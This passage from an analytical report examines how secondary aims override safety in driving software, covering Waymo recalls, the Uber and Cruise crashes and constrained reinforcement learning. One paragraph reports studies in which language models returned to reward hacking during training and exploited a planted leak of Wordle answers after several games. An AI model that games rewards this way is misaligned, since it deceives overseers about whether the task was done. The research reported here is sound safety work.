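At the penalty used, an agent that fails 59% of the time still scores better by moving than by standing still. If the penalty were 50, a beginner agent that succeeds half the time would score better by standing still. Raising the reward for arrival makes moving worthwhile at lower success rates. With a reward of 100 points and a penalty of 50, an agent scores better by moving if it succeeds at least 32% of the time.

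### How far the results extend

In most of these experiments, the researchers built the gap into the task. This lets them measure it, but the failure rate is then weak evidence of how often engineers make such mistakes. The collection of cases by Dharna and colleagues mostly excludes staged demonstrations and concentrates on behaviour that surprised researchers who were working on something else. It shows that unplanned gaps occur, but it can't be used to estimate a rate either, because nobody collects the projects in which nothing odd happened.

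The experiments also used few training runs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated each experiment with three random seeds (the starting numbers that set a program's random choices), and Liu and colleagues used five. If a formula led to bad behaviour in one in three training runs, an experiment with three seeds would have a 30% chance of not showing it, and one with five seeds a 13% chance. Osei reports one final policy for each version of the robot, on a single layout.

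It is debatable whether a more capable optimiser makes the failure worse or only reveals it. When blocking the ramp gives the highest average speed, it is the best policy under the proxy even before a controller finds it, so the fault is in the reward formula from the start. However, the policy doesn't affect drivers on the ramp until a controller finds it. An engineer can therefore reasonably blame the formula and still treat a larger network as a new hazard.

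More capable systems don't always do more reward hacking, because they may also be better at earning the reward by doing the task as intended. The clearest recent evidence comes from language models, which are very different from vehicle controllers. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models in training solved problems properly for a period, and some then returned to hacking. When the researchers made the problems easier, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving them, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer correctly, went back to hacking. The researchers then limited how many correct answers could count towards each training update. The tighter the limit, the sooner both models returned to hacking.

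Finding an exploit can also take experience. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had language models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a planted way to access the hidden answer. Three of the five models exploited it, often only after several games, and a model that had done so once almost always did so again. Some of these models would have passed a test that stopped after the first game or two. Similarly, a driving policy could pass its safety test and find an exploit later, if it keeps learning or engineers retrain it for longer on the same reward.

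## Recall filings and defect investigations of driverless cars

Nobody outside the company can compare the written objective of a driverless taxi on public roads with the intended one, as researchers can in simulation. Much of the available evidence comes from documents required by US law. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must send NHTSA a Part 573 report describing the defect, its history and the remedy in the manufacturer's own words. NHTSA can also open an investigation and demand records. The filings most relevant to wrong priorities come from Waymo, so they are better evidence about one company's software than about driverless cars in general.

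### A courtesy feature and a new predictor

In a report filed with NHTSA in December 2025, Waymo said its software has features to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. These features predated the problem. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and by mid-September it had deployed the release widely. The new predictions sometimes led the software to conclude that a Waymo car waiting for a school bus was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on too early.

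The first event Waymo knows of happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. The Atlanta incident, which may be the same event, led NHTSA to open an investigation in October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

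Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in how often its cars passed school buses. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and the update reached the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The recall covers 3,067 driving systems. Waymo counted 12 citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

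NHTSA estimated that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, which works out to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. Very few of those miles were near a stopped school bus, so the share of bus encounters that went wrong would be a more useful figure. NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, but the recall report doesn't include that number.

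### How a conflict can lie dormant

Waymo has not disclosed how its software compares the two aims. A made-up scoring rule can still show how a new predictor could cause the failure even if the priorities stayed the same.

Suppose waiting for a school bus with its stop arm out is worth 4 points, and getting out of a priority vehicle's way is worth 10 points times the estimated probability that the car is blocking it. The car then moves whenever that probability is above 40%.

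| Software | Estimated chance that the car is blocking the bus | Score for moving | Score for waiting | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old predictor | 10% | 1 | 4 | Wait |
| New predictor | 60% | 6 | 4 | Drive on |

The weights are the same in both rows and were wrong from the start, because the car should wait even if it is certainly in the bus's way. The mistake didn't matter with the old predictor because its estimate near a stopped bus never got high enough.

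An engineer could fix this by lowering the estimate, but a later release might raise it again. Making waiting worth more than 10 points would keep the car still whatever the predictor estimated. Waymo describes its remedy as a change of priority, which corresponds to the second, more durable fix. The same update contained other, unspecified improvements around school buses, so fewer passes would not prove that the priority change was responsible.

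It is harder to say whether a car with perfect perception would still have driven on. A bus with its stop arm out isn't about to leave, so a car with perfect predictions might rarely classify itself as impeding the bus. But if the car did stop in the bus's way, software that wrongly ranked clearing the way above staying stopped would make it drive on even with perfect predictions.

Testing the predictor alone could easily miss this failure, which occurs only when the prediction, the courtesy feature and a stopped school bus coincide. The new version may even have been more accurate in ordinary traffic. A system with 50 features has 1,225 pairs that might conflict, and any release can change which pairs are ever active together. Replaying recorded school bus encounters before every release would probably have exposed this failure.

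### The dispute over the school bus fix

On 5 November 2025, the day the rollout began, Waymo told the Austin school district in Texas by letter that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November, in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). They had recorded 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one of the five, a car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets during school travel hours.

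Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether Waymo had a fix and whether it planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced the recall on 5 December. It considered its recent fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

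The five later passes are weak evidence that the fix failed, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. Wilson (2026) says in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that all 19 Austin passes happened after the update, but the district's own letter contradicts this.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall's remedy was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's document, which states that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents is not public. Reuters reported in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) that the query will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

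The fix may still have helped even if most incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the update reached every car, while the period since then includes most of a school year. If NHTSA had counted 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 36 school weeks, the weekly rate would have fallen from about 2.2 to 0.8. The fleet also grew in that time, which would have increased the number of encounters.

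The later passes may also have different causes. NHTSA's investigation covered any pass of a bus that had its stop arm out or was preparing to load. The recall concerned cars that drove on to avoid impeding another vehicle.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate cars, has published preliminary findings on one case where a driverless car passed a school bus for a different reason. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

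Ranking waiting above courtesy would not have prevented that pass, because the car resumed after receiving wrong information. The pass also raises the question of how much weight the car should give one answer from a remote worker against what its own cameras detect. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers are an imperfect standard of comparison. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally.

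Wilson reports that Waymo, in reply to the query, said its cars have received no school bus citations since March 2026. This may reflect better driving, but a citation requires somebody to record the pass and issue the ticket. The number of passes per bus encounter would show more directly whether the driving has improved.

### Construction zones and competing safety aims

The school bus recall fits the pattern of a lesser aim overriding a safety constraint. The freeway recall of June 2026 differs because both competing aims concern safety. Waymo's software has to avoid hazards in open lanes and stay out of lanes closed for construction.

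The recall followed 13 events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, including some to improve how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into a closed lane.

In the amended report it filed with NHTSA on 2 July, Waymo blamed the six Phoenix events on a failure to recognise the closure. It used the "and/or" wording about wrong priorities only for the Bay Area, so at most seven of the 13 events involved wrong priorities. The recall covers software from March 2022 to May 2026, so Waymo did not trace this fault to a single release as it had the school-bus fault.

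Waymo doesn't name the hazards its cars were avoiding. One may have been a slow or stopped vehicle ahead, with an empty lane on the other side of the cones. Suppose the software gives staying behind that vehicle a risk score of 5 and entering the closed lane a score of 3, when the second score should be 8. Giving safety more weight overall would not help, because the error is in the ratio between two safety terms. Doubling the weight, for example, changes the scores to 10 and 6, and the car still crosses the cones.

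A correction can also be too strict. A car that never crosses a line of cones might hit a stopped lorry instead of swerving into an empty closed lane. Waymo wrote that the new software would "more appropriately prioritize construction zones over other freeway hazards", but did not explain what happens in such a case.

Waymo filed the first version of the report with NHTSA on 17 June. It promised better avoidance and detection of construction zones but did not mention priorities in the remedy. The July version added the change in priority and a rule to slow down when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Slowing down reduces the harm from entering a zone by mistake, so it is useful whichever explanation is right.

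Recall filings may reveal little about competing aims. In May, Waymo reported another recall to NHTSA (2026), this one about flooded roads. On faster roads, a car that detected a lane too flooded to cross might "slow but not stop". Detection had worked, at least in part, but the response was too weak. Perhaps the software was designed to account for the danger of stopping in fast traffic, but the defect description mentions no competing aim.

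### California's freeway ban and the November recalls

Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June 2026, and all its driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that three of the cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. A day later, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car briefly used the shoulder as it tried to get past highway patrol officers who were driving across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them.

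In the second incident, the software may have prioritized progress over obeying the police, or it may equally have classified the patrol cars as slow traffic. The video is consistent with both explanations, and telling them apart would require the software's records.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The ban covers both its commercial and driverless testing permits (MyNewsLA, *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrective action (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets.

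On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first, 26E086, concerns closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. Waymo had no software remedy yet, so it kept the cars off freeways.

These 11 incidents all happened after the summer's update, within 40 days. The 13 events behind the earlier recall happened within 38 days. The similar pace suggests that the update did not solve the wider problem, but the comparison is rough because the fleet had grown, the two recalls define the problem differently, and Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for either period.

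The comparison also does not show that the change in priority failed. According to the Reuters account in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo said that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it. This statement does not explain why, so the software might have ranked the closure too low again or might not have recognised it.

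The companion recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The software may have treated the instruction as lapsed once the officer was out of sight. If so, giving police instructions a higher priority would not be enough, because the software would no longer register an instruction to obey. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

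### What the filings leave out

Manufacturers write their own recall reports and choose the wording. Waymo left the separate field for the cause blank on both the school bus and freeway forms, and gave information about causes only in the defect descriptions and dated histories. The school bus account is fairly credible, since a company has little to gain from falsely reporting that its own software had a wrong priority. The freeway account is less useful because it links the possible faults with "and/or", so it would be true whichever fault was responsible.

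None of the reports explains how the software sets its priorities. "Prioritising" one aim over another could mean that the software uses a weighted sum with a badly chosen weight, or that it applies one written rule before another. Or engineers may have written down no priority and instead trained a model on human driving, in which people often clear the way for buses.

Each kind of fault needs a different repair. Changing a weight can alter behaviour in many other situations, so a car might start waiting indefinitely behind a broken-down bus. Reordering two rules has a narrower effect but only covers the situations those rules describe. Correcting a learned habit requires new training examples, and engineers then have to check whether the correction carries over to buses and streets that were not in those examples.

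NHTSA's information request gives an idea of what a proper diagnosis would need. For each school bus incident, the agency asked for video, the car's planned paths, its predictions of where other road users would go, and a short explanation of the software's decision. It also asked for extra data wherever the video was not enough to explain the behaviour, and for information on every relevant design change since March 2020. The recall report contains none of these records, which an investigator could use to check whether the software had predicted that the bus was about to move and which alternatives it had evaluated.

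### Tesla's rolling stops

A recall by Tesla in early 2022 is unusual because the company disclosed the exact rule. It covered about 54,000 cars with a test version of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that requires a person to supervise it, so these cars were not driverless. Tesla had deliberately included an option to roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The option worked only if all of the following were true:

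- The driver had switched it on.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph.
- The speed limit on every road into the junction was 30 mph or lower.
- Visibility was good enough.
- The car had detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

Otherwise the car came to a full stop. After meetings with NHTSA, Tesla agreed to disable the option with a software update.

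The cars did what Tesla intended, so there was no specification gap between the written rule and what its designers wanted. Tesla's intention conflicted with traffic law, which requires a full stop. Tesla had a reasonable argument that an empty junction poses little danger, and many human drivers behave the same way. But the rule relied on the car's sensors to detect whether the junction was empty. A full stop gives the car and its driver more time to notice a pedestrian the sensors missed at first, and the rule removed the stop in those cases.

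A more recent complaint about Tesla is unproven. In September 2026 a petitioner asked NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and supplied links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes and records that the agency opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition. Even if the claim is true, the cause might be a missed sign or a map without the zone's hours rather than a preference for speed.

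### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's broader defence is that its cars crash much less often than human drivers. When it announced the school bus recall, it claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, quoted in Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Rivers notes that by September 2026 it was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

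Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers is relevant evidence, and its system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA. If the comparison is sound, human drivers would probably have injured more people on the same trips than Waymo's cars did, even with the faults described in the recalls. But Waymo made the comparison itself, before the freeway incidents of October and November.

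An average over all driving can also hide a fault in a rare situation. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone adds miles to Waymo's total but no crash. The recall report lists no collisions, but the 12 cited passes are too few to establish that the risk was low. If each pass had carried a 20% chance of hitting a child, there would still have been about a 7% chance of no collisions. The true risk was probably far lower, because the cars' pedestrian detection was still working.

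## Investigations of the Uber and Cruise crashes

Recall filings rarely show what a car's software calculated in the seconds before a failure. Crash investigators can obtain the logs, interview staff and examine the vehicle, and their reports on two pedestrian crashes are detailed enough to distinguish a wrong priority from a perception failure, at least in part. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman after its software held off braking. In October 2023, a Cruise driverless taxi in San Francisco stopped after hitting a woman, then pulled over with her underneath.

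### The last six seconds in Tempe

A woman in Tempe was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit her. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the car's approach from its data.

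| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for her | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | Switches between vehicle and other | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
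| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering can no longer avoid her; a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software failed to predict that she was crossing. It based each prediction on an object's type and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the type changed, so each time it reclassified her, it had no record of her movement. It treated objects classified as "other" as stationary and expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane. It was not designed to consider that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk.

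### The one-second delay

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or a jerk above 5 m/s³. When it detected one, it withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The software did not alert her when the delay began.

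If braking within both limits could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car would brake as hard as they allowed. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually. It would not brake hard just to reduce the speed of impact.

Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms would otherwise cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. That concern is partly about safety. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, from a later recall over unexpected braking, warns that such braking may increase the risk of a rear-end collision. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The count doesn't show how many of the 25 followed needless braking.

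The delay can look sensible in a hypothetical case. Suppose the software detects 1,000 emergencies, of which only two are real, and 1% of needless hard stops lead to a rear-end crash. Braking every time would cause about ten rear-end crashes. Waiting a second would avoid many of them, and the operator could deal with the two real hazards, but only if they were watching the road and not a phone.

Even so, the rule made the car respond less when a hazard was more urgent. If braking at 6.9 m/s² would avoid a collision, the car could brake at once. If it took 7.1 m/s², the car waited a second and then, unless the danger had eased, only slowed gradually.

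A cost function with one fixed penalty per collision, like many in the published research, can produce the same behaviour. Once a collision is certain, braking can't remove that penalty, and harsh braking adds a penalty for discomfort. The investigators describe rules and thresholds in Uber's software, not a cost function, but those rules also didn't account for the benefit of a slower impact.

### What earlier braking could have done

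Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. This distance allows a rough calculation of what other braking rules would have achieved, ignoring the time the brakes take to respond.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate impact speed |
|---|---|
| As happened | 39 mph |
| No delay, same limits on braking and jerk | 31–35 mph |
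| No delay, jerk limit raised to 20 m/s³ | 22–23 mph |

Removing only the delay would have made a fairly small difference, because the old jerk limit, which restricted sudden changes in braking, meant the brakes took more than a second to reach full permitted force. The jerk limit therefore mattered at least as much as the delay. Even if the car had instantly braked as hard as the road surface allowed, it would have stopped less than two metres short of the pedestrian.

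A car that slows without stopping also gives a pedestrian more time to get out of the way. Volvo simulated how its factory-fitted emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulated braking began 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected the emergency. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the result is somewhat optimistic.

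Uber had disabled Volvo's system whenever its own was driving. The two companies said that the systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritise between commands from both systems.

### The probable cause and Uber's changes

According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the operator failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show and looked down from about six seconds before impact until one second before. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

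The investigators also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and its failure to address automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that seldom fails. They attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. They listed two other contributing factors, Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

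The investigators did not include the braking rules in their statement of probable cause. They accepted that a brief delay "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in an experimental system. But they objected to combining the delay with a rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable, because they found that the combination had increased the risk of testing on public roads. The delay depended on an alert operator, yet about five months before the crash Uber had begun cutting its crews from two operators to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed video of the operators at work.

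Uber stopped road testing the next day and resumed in December 2018 with a different design:

- The software no longer delayed braking, and it braked hard even if that could only lessen a crash.
- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, after Uber changed its own radar frequency.
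- Each car carried two operators, and a camera monitored the driver's attention.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay. This suggests the delay was unnecessary at the new top testing speed of 25 mph, but it is less informative about the previous limit of 45 mph, at which the software had to react to objects much further away. Uber also simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which braked more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber's engineers already knew how the crash had happened when they revised the software, so its success in this simulation is weak evidence that it would handle other hazards.

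### The second movement in San Francisco

In San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car. Cruise (2024) released an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after impact. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again and dragged her roughly 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. It finally stopped only because her body impeded its motion and the software registered the mismatch in wheel rotation as a fault. According to the law firm, Cruise's cars were programmed to travel up to 100 feet while looking for a safe place to pull over.

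Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says the manoeuvre was meant to minimise "safety risks and other disruption" after a collision. Clearing the lane served both aims, since another vehicle can run into a stopped car and a stopped car can obstruct traffic. The software chose whether to pull over or stay still based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe the impact seemed.

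Exponent traced the wrong choice to the software's recording of a frontal collision as a side impact. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software estimated her position incorrectly. The rules required the car to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept looking for a place to stop.

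The recall report does not mention the map error, and its remedy changes only the collision detection software. Cruise wrote that the update would have kept the car still in this crash.

### Clearing the lane or misreading the collision

Cruise's rules already called for an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian. The mistake therefore lay mostly in how the car identified the type of collision, and ranking pedestrian safety higher among the software's objectives would not have corrected that mistake.

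The rules also determined how sure the software had to be before moving. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues that the car should have needed approval from remote staff before it moved, because its recent data showed that it had probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, so waiting for them would have blocked the lane only briefly.

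Suppose the penalty is 1 point for a short wait and 10,000 points for dragging someone. Waiting is then better whenever the chance that someone is under the car exceeds 0.01%. It would be hard to show that the chance is that low when the car has just hit something it can't identify. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise had reasons to avoid leaving cars in traffic. Smart Cities Dive reports complaints about stranded Cruise vehicles almost from the start of service in summer 2022, and accusations that the cars interfered with emergency vehicles. These complaints probably don't explain the original design, because the recall covers software dating back to October 2021.

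A better example of progress outweighing caution came before either collision. The Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The prediction was correct, so more accurate perception would not have changed the decision. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California's rule on pedestrians in crosswalks, which requires approaching drivers to slow down or take other action as necessary for the pedestrian's safety. If the car had held its speed, it would have been further back when the Nissan threw her into its lane. The Nissan's driver also accelerated towards the crosswalk, so this behaviour is not unique to software.

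### Whether perfect perception would have prevented the harm

| Decision | Software's information at the time | Same decision with perfect perception? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber car does not slow for the woman before the last 1.2 seconds | Object not crossing the car's path | No |
| Uber car does not brake hard in the last 1.2 seconds | Bicycle in the car's path, collision imminent | Yes, if a hazard first appeared that late |
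| Cruise car speeds up towards the crosswalk | Pedestrian will leave the lane in time | Probably |
| Cruise car pulls over after stopping | Side impact, car not yet in the outermost lane | No |

Perfect perception would have prevented the Tempe crash. In Uber's later simulation, the revised software recognised the woman from about 88 metres away. Stopping from 45 mph in that distance requires braking at about 2.3 m/s², well below the level that triggered the delay.

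During the last 1.2 seconds, the software still classified her as a bicycle, but it had placed her in the car's path and calculated that a collision was imminent. Its braking rules then prevented a full response. A car with perfect perception and the same rules would also have waited if a child had run out from behind a parked van at the same distance. In Tempe, the aim of avoiding false alarms and harsh braking overrode safety after a perception failure had used up most of the available time.

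Cruise's software never had the essential facts about the impact, and if it had, its rules would have kept the car stopped. The pull-over is therefore weaker evidence of a wrong priority than Uber's delay in Tempe, although acting so quickly on a doubtful estimate was still a design choice.

The test of perfect perception is less useful for rules that exist because perception is imperfect. Uber's delay, for example, would have had no purpose without false alarms. A better test for such rules is whether the action was reasonable given how often the software's information was wrong. The delay was defensible only with a reliably attentive operator, and Cruise's immediate pull-over is hard to defend when help was seconds away.

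### Hindsight and the limits of two cases

The hazard in the Uber crash was foreseeable, not just obvious in hindsight. The company trained its operators to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, and its cars had driven the crash route about 50,000 times.

Cruise can claim more plausibly than Uber that it was surprised, at least by the first impact. Koopman quotes staff who called tracking a pedestrian through such a collision an "insane hypothetical". Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, although the car could have avoided her by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, as she landed in its lane. Surprise is a weaker defence for the car moving off again, because checking for an injured person after a collision is an ordinary precaution.

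After the crash, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles by then. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance would have been between about 5% and 39%. The crash is therefore consistent with the estimate, but a single event can't confirm it.

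Two crashes also can't show how often rules like these cause harm, or whether they prevent more harm than they cause. Investigators studied the delay in Tempe because it was active before a death. They had less reason to examine the times it may have prevented a needless hard stop and a rear-end crash. A fair assessment would need records of every time the delay began, including the many that ended without incident.

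The evidence from San Francisco is also less independent. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and the public version of its analysis omits much of the detail about how the software chose a response to a collision. Outside engineers therefore can't check how much certainty the rules required before the car moved, or how the software weighed blocking a lane against the chance that someone was under the car.

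## Trials of constraints, priorities and safety filters

Uber, Cruise and Waymo each repaired their software after a crash or a series of violations exposed the fault. Researchers have looked for more general designs that prevent a secondary aim from overriding safety. They have mainly tried learned multipliers, priority orderings and safety filters, and nearly all their trials were in simulation.

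### Learned multipliers

A training program with a multiplier λ repeats a short loop:

1. Run the current policy and add up its reward and its safety cost.
2. Adjust the policy to raise reward − λ × cost.
3. Replace λ with λ + η × (cost − d), or with zero if the result is negative.

Here d is the limit on the cost, and the step size η sets how fast the multiplier λ changes. With d at 25 and η at 0.02, a cost of 40 raises λ by 0.3 and a cost of 10 lowers it by 0.3. Zhang and colleagues also capped the multiplier and found that the choice of cap made little difference to their method.

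Paternain and colleagues tested this loop on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal in a square with five obstacles. They required 99.9% safety for each obstacle and gave each one its own multiplier. After 40,000 updates, the policy met all five requirements. The final multipliers ranged from 1.128, for a round obstacle that was easy to avoid, to 2.835, for a rectangle near the goal that forced a long detour.

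A policy trained with a fixed weight of 1.128 for all five obstacles failed to reach the required safety. A policy trained with a weight of 2.835 was safe but earned less reward than one trained with the learned multipliers. The comparison slightly favours the algorithm, because a designer could have given each obstacle its own fixed weight, though the designer would then have had to find five suitable values, which the algorithm does automatically. The multipliers also correctly indicated that avoiding the rectangle reduced the reward most, since removing it and retraining improved the reward more than removing any other obstacle.

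A penalty multiplier that suits one task can be far too high for another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated tasks. The largest multiplier that kept the return above 75% of its unpenalised level was 30 in two tasks, 10 in two others and 1 in the fifth.

### Overshoot during training

The multiplier adds up past excesses, so it reacts late. The numbers below are made up, with a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.02.

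| Round | Safety cost | Multiplier afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 55 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 40 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 25 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 12 | 1.44 |
| 6 | 8 | 1.10 |
| 7 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 35 | 1.20 |

The cost falls to its limit in round 4, but the multiplier is at its highest at that point, so the policy keeps getting more cautious. The multiplier then falls until the cost exceeds the limit again in round 8.

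Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compare the ordinary update to a controller that responds only to accumulated error. They add terms for the current excess and for how quickly the cost is changing, which damps the swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes an update that also estimates disturbances to the cost and compensates for them. It reduced the swings further, though only in simulation.

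*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks, measured how far four methods exceeded the safety limit while learning. The damped multiplier exceeded it by less than the ordinary one in every easy task where at least one of the two went over. In one task, a humanoid robot had to move forward without breaking a speed limit. All four methods met the safety limit by the end, but three had exceeded it while learning, and for one of them the average excess was larger than the limit itself.

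Overshoot does no harm inside a simulator, but it matters if a vehicle learns on real roads or if engineers stop training while the cost is above the limit.

### What an average limit permits

Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost over 128 test runs is below 25. A policy with zero cost in 99% of runs and a disastrous cost of 2,000 in the rest has a true average of 20, which is within the limit. If disasters happened once in 1,000 runs, a set of 128 test runs would include none about 88% of the time.

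A stricter limit on the average can provide a guarantee for whole runs. Suppose a designer wants a 99% chance that the vehicle never leaves the safe region during a run of 100 steps. By Paternain and colleagues' argument, limiting the average share of time outside the region to 0.01% is enough. This limit is a hundred times stricter than the 1% the designer might have written down, and there may be no policy that meets it.

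Another approach is to let the multiplier vary with the situation. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) describes a driving planner that learns a multiplier for each state. In theory, the multiplier is zero where the car is safe, finite at the edge of safety and infinite where no action can meet the limit. The theory in *EigenSafe* (2025) also requires a varying multiplier, but the program uses a single number, which grew large enough in the experiments to enforce the constraint.

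### Eight methods on the same tasks

CRAX has eight tasks, each with three difficulty levels, for a total of 24 task versions. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method ten times on each version, for 500 million steps. The table shows in how many tasks each method kept its average cost below the limit, and in how many of the 24 versions it earned the highest reward while doing so.

| Method | Safe, easy level | Safe, medium level | Safe, hard level | Highest safe reward |
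|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety term | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 |
| Fixed penalty | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Learned multiplier | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Damped multiplier | 8 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
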